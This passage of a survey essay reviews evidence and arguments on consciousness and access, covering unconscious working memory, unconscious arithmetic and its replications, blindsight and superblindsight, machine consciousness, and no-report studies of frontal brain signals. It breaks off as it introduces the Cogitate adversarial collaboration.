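These experiments rely on people's ratings of their own experience, so the criterion matters, as it did for inattentional blindness. Someone with a faint impression of the stripes may choose the lowest rating because she doesn't trust it. It would not take many such trials to produce Soto's result. If people had really seen the tilt on 16% of the trials they rated as unseen, and guessed on the rest, they would have been right 58% of the time. Trübutschek's result would need more. If people chose the right place on 69.1% of the mislabelled trials, as they did on the trials they rated as seen, the proportion of mislabelled trials would have to be

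(22.4 − 5) / (69.1 − 5) ≈ 27%

Alternatively, people may have guessed where the square was as soon as it disappeared, and then kept the guess in mind. They would not have seen the square, but they would have held an ordinary conscious thought in working memory, such as "probably top left".

Trübutschek and colleagues tested both explanations by recording the brain's magnetic fields. When people had seen the square, brain rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles a second weakened and stayed weak throughout the delay. This did not happen on unseen trials, even when people later chose the right place. The researchers also found traces of the chosen place long before the response on seen trials, but only around the time of the response on unseen trials.

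This is good evidence that people were not holding on to an early guess. It is weaker evidence against mislabelling, because people would have mislabelled the trials on which they saw least, and the brain's response on those trials might also have been weak. The researchers also trained a program to tell seen trials from unseen ones and applied it to the unseen trials, but the results were too noisy to be conclusive. The weakened rhythms are a sign of consciousness only in that they accompany reports of seeing, so Block could say that people briefly experienced the square without having access to it.

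Timo Stein and colleagues argued for a stricter test of unconscious working memory, using only stimuli that people can't detect at all. Trübutschek's participants could often tell whether there had been a square (d′ = 1.5), although those who were better at this did not locate unseen squares significantly better. Soto and Silvanto (2016), in *Is conscious awareness needed for all working memory processes?*, replied that some existing studies already met Stein's standard, and that such weak stimuli may leave the brain with too little information to store.

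A much larger study has since come close to meeting the demand. Franco-Martínez, Rey-Sáez and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect*, repeated Soto's experiment in 19 laboratories with 531 people, who each did 720 trials with a two-second delay. The team included Soto and David Shanks, a prominent sceptic about unconscious influences on thinking. People were right on 55% of the trials they rated as unseen. Those who were better at detecting the first patch also did somewhat better at remembering its tilt (r = 0.228), which is what one would expect if some "unseen" trials were mislabelled. But the team also fitted a line to these results:

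accuracy = 0.521 + b × d′

Here b is how much accuracy rises with a person's d′ for detecting the patch. The line predicts that a person who could not detect the patch at all, and so could not have been hiding a faint experience of it, would still be correct about the remembered tilt 52.1% of the time. Noisy measurements of d′ would make the line too flat and this figure too high, but the team found that their measurements were very reliable. Gambarota, Tsuchiya and Pastore's meta-analysis of earlier studies, *Unconscious Visual Working Memory*, also supports the effect, though the effect's size varies a good deal with how experimenters hide the stimulus and test memory.

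So the brain probably stores a little information about things people have not seen. But the effect is small, at two extra correct answers in a hundred, and we can't be sure how much of the larger effects in other experiments comes from faint experiences.

### Memory without sustained firing

Trübutschek and colleagues found no lasting trace of the unseen square's location after the first second or so. This suggests that the brain was storing it without the continued firing of neurons that psychologists used to assume kept a memory going. The team's explanation uses a model that Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks published in 2008.

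When a group of neurons fires in response to the square, calcium builds up at the connections between them and makes each further spike more likely to release neurotransmitter. Firing also uses up some of the neurotransmitter, but the supply recovers much faster than the calcium clears, so the connections stay stronger for a few seconds, even if the neurons fall silent. If a general signal reaches the whole network in that time, such as the one produced by the question "Where was it?", the neurons with the strengthened connections respond most, and the original pattern of firing returns. Researchers call this "activity-silent" memory.

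Trübutschek and colleagues simulated a network of this kind. When the mask was weak, the neurons for the target's location kept reactivating on their own during a three-second delay, and the network recalled the location almost perfectly. When the mask was stronger than a critical value, the neurons stayed silent, but the recall signal still brought back roughly the right location more often than chance. With the mask close to the critical value and some random noise, the simulated trials split almost evenly between the two patterns. Similarly, people sometimes saw the square and sometimes didn't.

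The model does not easily explain memory over longer delays. The strengthening in the simulation fades with a time constant of four seconds, so about 29% of it would remain after five seconds and only 2% after 15. But Bergström and Eriksson's participants did no worse after 15 seconds than after five, so either something refreshes the traces or the brain stores the objects differently.

Some evidence suggests that neurons do keep firing, at least at first. Gambarota, Luria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Unconscious*, measured a brain signal that is stronger on the side opposite a remembered item and grows with the number of items remembered, up to three or four. Participants compared the tilt of a masked patch with that of a second patch about 1.3 seconds later, and were right on 56.4% of the trials on which they said they hadn't seen the first patch's tilt. The signal was stronger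 when they answered these trials correctly than when they didn't. But only 14 of the 24 participants had enough trials for this analysis, and those 14 were not reliably better than chance. The signal also appeared when only a mask had been shown, so it may have come from the effort to remember something on that side of the screen. Even if the signal does represent the unseen tilt, a second of firing could come before a longer silent stage, as Gambarota and colleagues acknowledge.

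Silent storage makes it harder to equate what someone is remembering with what she is experiencing. Even when people had seen the square, traces of its location in their brain activity came and went during the delay. If experience requires active neurons, as Lamme and the workspace theorists both think, these people were not experiencing the location for the whole time they remembered it. Dehaene, one of Trübutschek's co-authors, can accept this, because on his theory information that the brain stores only in its connections is outside the workspace and so not conscious. But he has to weaken his earlier claim that information usually has to be conscious to last more than a moment.

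A silent store would also help critics of overflow, because it might have held the rectangles in Sligte's experiment without participants experiencing them during the gap. But the experiments on unseen stimuli have tested only one or two items at a time, so they give little reason to think the store could hold 16.

### What people can do with unseen contents

Working memory is supposed to store information and also let people pick out what matters for a task and work on it. In experiments reported in *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized*, a cue indicated which of two hidden stimuli people would need. They did better than chance only when they were conscious of the cue. Brain scans suggested that people retained only the relevant stimulus when they could see both, but retained both when they could see neither.

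Attention seems similarly inflexible in *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task* (Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson, 2025). A cue indicated which side of the screen a hidden target would probably appear on, but was wrong on a fifth of the trials. People remembered unseen targets better than chance only when the cue was right. When it was wrong, they apparently couldn't redirect their attention to a target they hadn't seen.

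Trübutschek, Dehaene and their colleagues then tested whether people can also mentally change something they did not consciously see, which CEA's *Activity silent non conscious working memory at work* treats as the test of a genuine unconscious working memory. They asked people to rotate the remembered location of a target in their heads and report where it would end up. People did this better than chance even for targets they had not seen. But when they had to rotate the location, their brain rhythms weakened as they had for seen targets, and traces of their guess appeared. People seem to have first turned the silent trace into a conscious guess and then rotated the guess. The researchers concluded that silent storage is a passive kind of short-term memory.

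Given this evidence, workspace theorists can reasonably say that unseen contents are stored, but not in *working* memory. However, this would be true by definition if they counted only conscious contents as working memory. The rotation experiment helps because it suggests that changing a stored content requires consciousness, whatever we call the store.

### Inside and outside the focus of attention

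Contents can also be in working memory without the person thinking about them. Suppose you have to remember the rents of two flats while you work out whether you can afford the first. In many models, the first rent is in the focus of attention and the second is outside it. People saw or heard such contents clearly to begin with, so nobody can object that the stimulus was too faint.

In a 2016 study, Nathan Rose and colleagues had people remember two items, then told them which one would be tested first. Brain recordings soon stopped showing any trace of the other item, though people could still recall it if the next test required it. A magnetic pulse to the brain briefly brought the trace back. The other item seems to have stayed in memory without detectable brain activity.

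Someone who thinks people experience everything in working memory must explain how they could experience the silent item. The view that people experience only what is in focus, which some versions of the workspace theory imply, is easier to defend. Block doesn't need to choose between these views, because he thinks experience depends on activity in sensory areas, which remembering something may or may not produce.

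Introspection doesn't help much here. While you think about the first rent, you may sense that the second is available. That could be a faint experience of the second rent, or just a feeling that you could recall it if you tried. Checking brings it into focus, so the refrigerator light problem arises for memory as well as for vision.

### Working memory as the place of conscious thought

Many psychologists have assumed that the contents of working memory are conscious. In Alan Baddeley's influential model, a "central executive" directs separate stores for sounds and for images. He later added a buffer that combines information from different sources, and people retrieve this information consciously.

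In his 2015 book *The Centered Mind*, Peter Carruthers argues that working memory holds only what is conscious. On his account, people keep something in working memory by directing attention at sensory areas of the brain, which broadcasts what those areas represent and so makes it conscious. Working memory therefore contains only things with a sensory form, such as images and inner speech. Beliefs, goals and decisions have no sensory form, so he concludes that they never enter working memory and are never conscious, though they influence which words and images come to mind.

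If you are wondering how to get to a wedding and say to yourself, "I'll take the train," you seem to have consciously made a decision. Carruthers thinks you are conscious only of the sentence. The sentence doesn't settle what you will do, because that depends on further unconscious processes, such as taking yourself to have decided and wanting to stick to it. One might reply that a decision can include its normal consequences, just as signing a contract commits you although other people have to enforce it. Some people also say they often think without words or images. Carruthers replies that they interpret their imagery so quickly that they mistake the interpretation for a thought they are directly aware of.

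Soto's results with unseen patches are evidence against the claim that everything in working memory is conscious, but not against the claim that all conscious thought takes place in working memory. Carruthers can also deny that the patches are in working memory, on the grounds that attention is not keeping them active.

Gomez-Lavin (2021) objects to any theory that explains consciousness or reasoning in terms of working memory. He argues that no single system in the brain both maintains and manipulates information, so working memory is not a natural kind (a category, like gold, that matches a real division in nature). If he is right, saying that conscious thought happens in working memory only redescribes conscious thought. The results on silent storage partly support his view, since maintaining a content and changing it seem to involve different processes. But workspace theorists could drop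 the term "working memory" and still ask which processes make a content conscious.

### Taylor's grey area

The philosopher Henry Taylor defends the opposite view in *Natural Kinds and the Science of Perception* (2026), arguing that working memory is a natural kind. But he understands natural kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together, so something with many but not all of the properties can be a borderline member.

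In Scientific American's *How working memory could give rise to consciousness*, Taylor applies this to Soto's patch and suggests that the patch is neither fully in working memory nor fully out of it. The experiments fit this description quite well. The trace of an unseen patch lasts for seconds, survives distraction and affects a later decision, as ordinary contents of working memory do, but people seem unable to prioritise it or work on it. Taylor had earlier argued similarly that supposed cases of unconscious perception are often borderline cases of perception.

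Taylor favours the global workspace theory and thinks working memory and consciousness are closely linked. He therefore raises the possibility that there is a grey area between conscious and unconscious as well. If Soto's patch is a borderline case of both working memory and consciousness, it is no longer a counterexample to the link. This would also fit the case of people who hesitate over the lowest rating because they are not sure whether they saw anything.

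But borderline cases of working memory don't give us much reason to expect borderline cases of experience. Whether a faint trace counts as working memory depends partly on how psychologists use the term, so there may be no definite answer. It is harder to accept that there is no definite answer to whether the patch looked like anything to the person. If it definitely did not, then a content can be partly in working memory without being experienced at all.

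## Reasoning with and without experience

When Trübutschek's participants had to rotate the remembered position of a square they had not seen, they apparently turned that position into a conscious guess first. This suggests that people can store information they do not experience but cannot manipulate it unconsciously. Some psychologists disagree because they have found signs that people can do sums they are not aware of seeing.

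### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, showed people equations such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" in one eye and hid them by flashing patterns to the other. After up to two seconds, a visible digit appeared, which they read aloud. They were slightly faster if the digit was the answer to the hidden equation, here 2. To solve the subtraction, they would have had to keep the result of one step and use it in the next.

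The same experiment showed no effect for additions, although people find visible additions easier than visible subtractions. In a later experiment, people judged whether visible sums such as "9 + 6 = 15" were correct. They made mistakes on 3.2% of trials if a hidden sum had the same answer, and on 4.4% if it didn't. Sklar and colleagues concluded that people can do both addition and subtraction unconsciously.

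The conclusion depends heavily on how the team decided who had not seen the subtractions. After the main task, participants had to say whether the first digit of a hidden equation was odd or even. The team excluded 21 of the 42 participants because they did reliably better than chance, and four more because they said they had seen something. It based its conclusion on the remaining 17.

Shanks (2017), in *Regressive research*, argues that this selection was bound to produce misleading results. If you pick out the students who did worst in an exam, some of them were just unlucky on the day, and as a group they will do closer to the average in the next one. Similarly, some of the 17 probably saw more than their scores suggest. Their average score on the odd-or-even test was 0.785 standard deviations below that of all 42 people. The correlation between that test and the priming effect (how much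 faster people read the right answer) was only 0.198, so one would expect the 17 to be below average on priming by much less:

0.198 × (−0.785) ≈ −0.155 standard deviations

The average priming effect among all 42 people was 10.8 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 24. Even if priming and awareness came from the same source, the 17 people selected as unaware should therefore have shown an effect of about 10.8 − 0.155 × 24 ≈ 7 milliseconds. They showed an effect of about 15, but with so few people the margin of error ran from 6.9 to 23.4, so the data are only just compatible with Shanks's explanation. His argument shows that this way of selecting unaware people cannot establish unconscious arithmetic, but not that unconscious arithmetic is impossible.

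A number usually primes nearby numbers more strongly than distant ones, so someone who had worked out the answer 2 should read 3 faster than 6. Sklar and colleagues' data also fail to show this pattern. When other researchers reanalysed the additions and subtractions together, allowing for differences between the digits people had to read, they found slightly more support for no priming than for priming.

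### Replications and the wider dispute

In 2019, Karpinski and colleagues published a direct replication of the arithmetic experiment, but critics disputed that too. A related finding from 2012 has also fared badly. François Ric and Dominique Muller had reported that people could follow a hidden instruction. When the word "add" flashed up too briefly to see, followed by a hidden 2 and 3, people responded faster to a visible 5, but not when the hidden instruction was only to represent the digits.

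This would have been remarkable, because people would have had to read the instruction, remember it, and apply it to digits they had not seen. But the test of awareness was weak. People had to name both hidden digits out of all the possible pairs, so someone who had seen one could still fail. They also didn't have to say whether they had seen the instruction.

In *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, Tal and Mudrik (2024) repeated the experiment with three times as many trials per person. They made the hidden stimuli as strong as possible for each person without the person seeing them. They tested 269 people, 126 of whom gave usable data, and found no effect. Asking people on every trial what they had seen might have changed how they did the task, so they ran a second experiment that followed the original more closely, and again found no effect.

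Their result fits an experiment that Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene published in 2009. People could do one simple operation on a digit they hadn't seen, but they could not use the result in a second operation, for example by adding 2 and then comparing the total with 5.

Arithmetic is one case of what psychologists call unconscious integration, in which the brain forms a new representation from two or more parts that the person is not aware of. Mudrik had earlier reported that people unconsciously register whether an object fits its surroundings, but larger studies, including one of Mudrik's own, did not confirm this. Rabagliati and colleagues also failed to replicate findings that people understand hidden sentences. Among the positive results, *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* reports that people can combine information about whether each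 of two hidden numbers is above or below five.

The psychologist Ran Hassin, the senior member of Sklar's team, argued in 2013 that unconscious processes can perform every basic high-level function that conscious ones can. His reasons were partly theoretical. Conscious processes can handle so little at a time that he thought it would be surprising if evolution had left all the difficult work to them. Hesselmann and Moors (2015), in *Definitely maybe*, thought the evidence supported only a more cautious view. Goldstein and Hassin (2017), in a paper also titled *Definitely maybe*, welcomed that view as an improvement on flat denial.

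Some researchers have suggested that the findings conflict because flashing patterns suppress a hidden stimulus less when people attend elsewhere, so people process more of its meaning. Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023), in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, tested this with hidden numbers and found that moving people's attention made no difference. There is reasonable evidence that people process single hidden numbers and words, but little reliable evidence that they can reason from several.

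Even if people cannot reason from hidden stimuli, we don't know whether lack of experience is the reason. A hidden equation also produces a weak signal, which on the workspace theory doesn't reach the systems that would do the reasoning. Tal and Mudrik suggest that their results count against theories that do not define consciousness by its function, such as higher-order theories. But Rosenthal's claim that thoughts are nearly as useful when they are unconscious is about ordinary beliefs and desires, which can be strong and long-lasting, unlike the signal from a briefly shown, masked word.

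### What people with blindsight can do

Blindsight patients can respond to things in plain view that they say they cannot see, so they might show more clearly what experience contributes. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) describes how the research began with a monkey called Helen. Humphrey's supervisor, Larry Weiskrantz, had removed her primary visual cortex, and she seemed completely blind. While Weiskrantz was away, Humphrey sat and played with her, offering her treats if she responded to anything by sight. Within a week she would touch a small flashing light, and after seven years she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor.

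Weiskrantz then tested D.B., a man who had lost half his visual field after surgeons removed a growth from his visual cortex. When Weiskrantz persuaded him to guess, D.B. could say where objects in the blind half were and what shape they had. He was astonished, because the guesses did not seem to him to come from anything he could see.

Philosophers often illustrate what is missing in blindsight with the example of a thirsty patient. If there is a glass of water in his blind field, he may guess correctly that it is there when asked, but he won't reach for it unprompted. This may seem to show that experience is what allows people to use information in reasoning and action.

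Block argued in 1995 that this inference is too quick, and it is the confusion his paper's title refers to. The patient has no experience of the glass, but he also has no access, in Block's sense, to the information that it is there, which is enough to explain why he doesn't reach for it. He may lack access *because* he lacks experience, but the example doesn't show this.

The illustration also oversimplifies behaviour. Strokes had destroyed T.N.'s primary visual cortex on both sides, yet he walked down a cluttered corridor without a stick and avoided the obstacles. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues, who reported the case in 2008, say he was not aware of having done so. Like Helen, he used visual information without prompting. But he could steer round a box without thinking that there was one, and he could not have reasoned about why someone had left it there.

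Humphrey thinks that experience provides a sense of self. People with blindsight do not regard their ability to see as their own, and he suggests that someone with no sensations would have no sense of being anyone. But the blindsight patient D.B. also lacked the information that normally tells people why they know something. People with ordinary experience may disown a lucky hunch for the same reason. Humphrey's claim would have better support if a patient could reason freely from what was in his blind field and still felt that the knowledge was not his.

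Other philosophers hold that experience helps to explain access. La Manna attributes to Uriah Kriegel the view that a state is accessible because it is an experience, much as a glass is fragile because of its molecular structure. On Block's version, being an experience contributes to a state's becoming accessible. La Manna rejects both views, arguing that Kriegel's conflicts with the workspace theory and with evidence about attention, and that the contribution Block describes is made by some property other than experience. Block could reply that experience is a kind of brain activity, so the effects of that activity are effects of experience. The strength of this reply depends on the case for identifying experience with that activity.

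### Is blindsight really unconscious?

All of this assumes that patients experience nothing in the blind field. Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that they do have conscious vision there, but it is so poor and unlike ordinary seeing that they are reluctant to call it seeing. On his view, in signal detection terms, they have some sensitivity and a strict criterion, like the observer in the first section who was good at telling flashes from blanks but rarely said yes.

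Some of what patients say supports this. G.Y., the patient whom Kentridge studied, sometimes described fast movement in his blind field as a dark shadow, or said he had a feeling that something had happened. Other patients say they are aware of nothing when asked to answer yes or no, but choose the middle of the scale when asked to rate how clear their experience was. If Phillips is right, the thirsty patient may fail to reach for the glass because he sees it too badly, and we can learn little from blindsight about thought without experience.

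Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied that a strict criterion does not explain all the findings together. Navindra Persaud and colleagues made stimuli in G.Y.'s sighted field fainter until he did equally well in both fields. He still said he was aware of the stimuli more often in the sighted field, which poor vision by itself can't explain.

Earlier, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey had found that G.Y. was more sensitive to some stimuli when he chose between two intervals than when he said whether a stimulus was there, even though their measure of sensitivity removes the effect of a strict criterion. People with normal vision did not show this difference with very faint stimuli. However, a criterion that shifts from trial to trial would lower G.Y.'s measured sensitivity only when he had to say whether a stimulus was there.

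Phillips can say that G.Y. was more cautious about his blind field because his experience there was so odd. Michel and Lau answer that a difference in criterion may itself be a difference in what someone perceives. Lau's own theory allows this, since it makes experience depend on whether the brain treats a signal as real. The dispute therefore depends on the same question about the criterion that divides workspace theorists from their critics. The evidence shows that G.Y.'s awareness was worse than his performance would suggest, but not that he had no experience at all.

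### Superblindsight

Block avoids these uncertainties by stipulating the details of an imagined case, the superblindsighter. Thoughts about an X in this person's blind left field come to him unprompted, and he can compare them with his vision on the right, where an X looks like something to him.

The story seems coherent because people often know something, such as that it is about noon, without any sensation to indicate it. Daniel Dennett objected, much as workspace theorists do, that it seems coherent only because the superblindsighter knows so little about the X. But a person who has read a detailed description of an X can know a great deal about it without its looking like anything to them, so the amount of information cannot be all that matters.

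No real case of superblindsight is known. Helen comes closest, since she acted on what was in front of her without prompting, but she could not say whether she had any experience, and running round obstacles is weak evidence of reasoning. In 2006, Arash Sahraie and colleagues reported on twelve patients who had practised detecting patterns in their blind areas for three months. The patients got better at it, but they reported more awareness of the patterns. If training could turn blindsight into superblindsight, one would expect them to improve without becoming more aware. Information may become an experience when it becomes easy enough to use, or training may have strengthened a visual signal on which access and experience both depend.

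A machine that reasoned well but experienced nothing would be another case of access without experience. Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* in 2026 that silicon-based AI is unlikely to become conscious however intelligent it is, partly because intelligence and consciousness are different. Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, agrees that they differ, and suggests we confuse them because the only intelligent things we had met before were conscious. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence too broadly, as "doing, or performing functions". On that definition, if an AI system had the functions that research on people has linked to consciousness, such as global availability and metacognition, they would count only as more intelligence, and no experiment on its abilities could be evidence that it was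 conscious. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth, hold in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) that intelligence and consciousness are separable in principle, but that many proposed signs of consciousness are also features that general intelligence needs. Fleming is right that a definition cannot settle whether availability is enough for experience. However, Seth, Block and Tononi also argue that computation may not be enough for consciousness and that consciousness may depend on what a system is made of, and Fleming's objection does not address those arguments.

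### Experience as a source of reasons

Some philosophers think that even if a superblindsighter could exist and his thoughts about the X were always right, he would still lack something that matters for reasoning. In their view, experience gives people both information and reasons for what they think.

John Campbell argues for this in his 2002 book *Reference and Consciousness*. Suppose you are in a crowded room and a friend says, "That woman is a judge." You can follow some of what he says, and perhaps even guess which way to point, but you don't know whom he means until you pick her out visually. Campbell thinks that consciously attending to her gives you this knowledge, and also explains why it makes sense to look at *her* to check the claim, or to walk over to *her*. A blindsight patient who points correctly at something can think "whatever is over there", but on Campbell's view he cannot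 think "that thing".

This plausibly describes the ordinary case, but the comparison with blindsight has the same weakness as the example of the thirsty patient. A blindsight patient lacks both access to the object and experience of it, so either lack could explain his trouble in thinking about it. The experiment in which people's attention spread across an object they could not see also suggests that the brain can select a particular object without the person experiencing it. Campbell can reply that the brain can select an object without the person knowing which object it is. But then he needs to say why availability to reasoning would not provide that knowledge, since it seems to do so for the superblindsighter.

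Declan Smithies connects attention to reasons more directly, holding that attention is the kind of consciousness that makes a content fully accessible for the rational control of thought and action. If you experience the hum of a refrigerator without attending to it, the hum is only partly accessible to you. Information in a patient's blind field can influence his guesses, but according to Smithies it gives him no reason to believe anything, because he does not experience it. But people such as G.Y. seem to attend to things they don't see, so Smithies has to say that this kind of selection is not attention in his sense.

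A thought experiment by Laurence BonJour lends some support to his view about reasons. BonJour imagines a clairvoyant who can reliably tell where the President is but has no evidence that he has this power. When the belief that the President is in New York comes to him, accepting it seems irrational, even though it is true. Similarly, it seems irrational for the superblindsighter to accept the first thought about an X that occurs to him.

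Both of them could check whether their beliefs were correct, however. After a few hundred correct answers, the superblindsighter would have an excellent reason to trust these thoughts. Smithies can accept this and say that the reason would come from the superblindsighter's experiences of being right, whereas someone who sees an X doesn't need such a record. That difference seems true of how adults ordinarily think. But people who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process will say that the superblindsighter was justified from the start, and that BonJour's example only shows how odd it feels to have a belief one can't explain.

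Jacob Berger, Bence Nanay and Jake Quilty-Dunn raise a further objection. If experience consists in some function, such as being available to the rest of the mind, then it isn't clear why that function should be what justifies beliefs. If experience is something over and above any function, it is mysterious why only states that have it could justify anything. Smithies would not accept either point without argument, since he thinks it is a basic fact that experience gives us reasons. His opponents see no need for such a fact. Both sides would expect the same behaviour from a superblindsighter who had learned to trust himself, so experiments on reasoning are unlikely to decide between them.

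### What it is like to think

Reasoning may also have its own experiential character. Galen Strawson compared a French speaker with someone who knows no French, both listening to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences seem to differ, and Strawson thinks this is because understanding is a kind of experience. On this view, grasping that a conclusion follows might feel like something even when no words or images accompany it.

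Critics such as Peter Carruthers and Jesse Prinz think that sensory experience explains the difference. The French speaker hears the sounds as separate words, and may form images or feel alarmed at what she hears. This explanation is hard to refute because a defender of Strawson has to find two people whose experiences differ only in what they understand, and differences in understanding nearly always come with differences in imagery and feeling.

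If Strawson is right, the superblindsighter's thought that there is an X on his left is itself an experience, so his access to the X comes with some experience. He would still lack any *visual* experience of the X, which is enough for Block's purpose if his opponent holds that consciously seeing something in front of one's eyes is just having access to it.

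## Do frontal brain signals reflect experience or its report and use?

Workspace theorists and many higher-order theorists think that experience depends on frontal areas, while Block, Lamme and the supporters of integrated information theory think it depends on areas at the back of the brain. Frontal areas are usually more active when people say they saw something than when they say they didn't, so many experiments seem to favour the frontal view. But people who say they saw something have also used what they saw in other ways, and most of those uses involve frontal areas too.

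Suppose an experimenter repeatedly flashes the same patch of stripes, so faint that you see it about half the time, and you press a button to report whether you did. On the trials when you see it, you were probably a little more attentive beforehand. Afterwards you notice the patch, remember it until you can answer, decide on your answer and prepare to press the button. The difference in brain activity between seen and unseen trials may therefore come from the causes and effects of the experience as well as the experience itself.

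Experimenters can remove some of these effects by making people wait to respond. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in which epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains could not prepare a response until 650 milliseconds after the stripes appeared. Their prefrontal cortex still responded more strongly to stripes they saw than to stripes they missed. So preparing a movement cannot explain the difference, but deciding and remembering could.

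### Taking away the report

In 2014, Stefan Frässle and colleagues studied binocular rivalry without relying on reports. In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different image and experience switches between the two. When you watch stripes drift across a screen, your eyes follow them slowly and then jump back. According to *The No-Report Paradigm*, when the two eyes are shown stripes drifting in opposite directions, the slow movements follow the direction you experience. Experimenters can therefore work out what you see without asking.

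Frässle and colleagues first checked that participants' eye movements matched their reports, then scanned their brains while the participants either reported each switch in what they saw or just watched. When participants reported the switches, activity changed in visual, parietal and frontal areas. When they just watched, the changes in visual and parietal areas remained, but those in frontal areas largely disappeared. The researchers concluded that frontal areas are involved in reporting and introspection rather than in rivalry itself.

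This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a scanner measures blood flow to patches of brain that contain huge numbers of neurons. If half the neurons in a frontal patch responded to leftward motion and half to rightward motion, then when experience switched, one half would fire more and the other half less. The total would stay the same, so the scanner would show no change, even though the neurons followed what the person saw.

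Experiments on the P3b raise a similar problem for a different signal. The P3b is a positive voltage over the top and back of the head that peaks 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus. Workspace theorists used to treat it as a sign of ignition, because it was large when people reported a stimulus and small or absent when they missed it.

In 2012, Michael Pitts and colleagues recorded people's brain activity during a demanding task, while lines in the background sometimes formed a square. When asked after 240 squares, more than half the people had not noticed any. Everyone then repeated the task, and this time they all saw the squares. In a final round, their task was about the squares themselves. Seeing the squares went with a difference in the response over the back of the head at about 300 milliseconds, whether or not the squares mattered to the task. The P3b brain response appeared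 only in the final round.

Michael Cohen, Pitts and colleagues found the same in 2020 with pictures of animals and objects, some of which they hid with masks. Visible pictures produced a strong P3b when people had to report what they saw, and none when they didn't have to. So the P3b is not a sign of experience, since people can see something clearly without producing one. Dehaene now thinks ignition can begin about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus, well before the P3b peaks. This makes the theory compatible with the results, but the theory loses one of its best-known pieces of evidence.

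### Signals that remain

Other late signals persist without a report. In 2021, Claire Sergent and colleagues played people speech sounds in noise, at levels from inaudible to clear. If the brain's late response grew with the strength of the sound, a sound of middling strength should produce a middling response on most trials. Workspace theorists think there is a threshold, so the same sound should produce a strong response on some trials and almost none on others. Responses split this way from about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound, even when people only had to listen. When the experimenters interrupted them at random to ask what was on their minds, the late activity predicted whether they said they had heard the sound.

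This is good evidence that something like ignition occurs without a task, but weaker evidence that experience needs frontal areas, because only some frontal parts of the network seemed to differ with and without a task.

Vishal Kapoor and colleagues provided more direct evidence about the frontal cortex in 2022. They recorded from many individual neurons in the prefrontal cortex of macaques during binocular rivalry, and used eye movements to infer which direction of motion the monkeys saw. A program could identify the perceived direction from the neurons' activity, including when perception switched by itself while the display stayed the same. It could also identify the direction of ordinary moving patterns when the monkeys kept their eyes still, which suggests that the neurons were not only controlling the eyes. *Neuronal discharges in the prefrontal cortex reflect changes in conscious perception*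 (2019), an earlier abstract, places such recordings in a longer line of work on monkeys, which shows that the proportion of neurons that follow what the animal perceives, rather than what its eyes receive, grows from early visual areas to later ones.

Kapoor's result shows what a scanner could miss, though such studies usually involve only about two highly trained animals. Recordings from people give less clear results. Stockart and colleagues showed faint faces to 29 patients and trained a program to tell seen faces from missed ones on trials when the patients gave reports. They then tested the program while patients only watched faces of two strengths, assuming that patients would see the stronger ones more often. The program could distinguish the two strengths from activity in the visual cortex on the underside of the brain, but not from parietal or frontal activity. The researchers warn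 against concluding that frontal areas are irrelevant, partly because each electrode pools the activity of many neurons. In a patient with much finer electrodes, individual parietal neurons responded to the strength of a vibration even when the patient gave no report.

People may also pay less attention when they have nothing to report, and so see less. Some of the drop in frontal activity could therefore come from a loss of experience. This is less of a problem for Frässle's experiment, because people's eye movements showed that their perception kept switching.

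### Thinking without being asked

Block accepts that frontal signals can persist without a report, but argues that this does not make them part of experience. Someone watching patterns change may think "now it's going left" although nobody has asked. A monkey with nothing else to do might do something similar, which Block calls the bored monkey problem. The frontal activity could then come from thinking about the experience. In 2019, he proposed replacing no-report experiments with no-cognition ones, in which people have experiences but do not think about them.

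Block's model was a 2015 experiment by Jan Brascamp and colleagues. They used binocular rivalry between displays so similar that people could not tell when their perception switched from one to the other, although the researchers had evidence that it did. The frontal and parietal activity that usually accompanies switches was largely absent. People who don't notice a change can't be thinking about it, so experiments like this one remove the thoughts that worry Block.

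In 2020, Ian Phillips and Jorge Morales replied that this begs the question. Those who think experience partly consists in cognition will say that removing cognition from an experiment also removes experience. Treating the remaining brain activity as the neural basis of experience assumes that experience does not need cognition, which the experiment was supposed to show.

Block can answer that his opponents don't count every kind of cognition as part of experience. Workspace theorists distinguish broadcasting a content from what the receiving systems do with it, and higher-order theorists distinguish being aware of seeing red from deliberately reflecting on it. So removing idle thoughts about a display need not remove what these theorists consider essential. But an experimenter would have to remove the thoughts and leave the broadcast intact, and it isn't clear how anyone could tell that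 this had happened. In Brascamp's experiment, it isn't clear that people's experience changed during the switches, because their brains may have switched from one eye's input to the other's without anything looking different.

Such experiments could still be useful despite Phillips and Morales's argument, though a positive result would be more informative than a negative one. If the prefrontal cortex represented what people saw even when they could not notice any change, idle thoughts would be a poor explanation, and cognitive theories would gain support. If it didn't, the result could mean either that experience does not need the prefrontal cortex or that there was no experience of a change.

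### The Cogitate study

The Cogitate consortium tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the results. Their co-authors included Dehaene and two leading integrated information theorists, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi. Both sides agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

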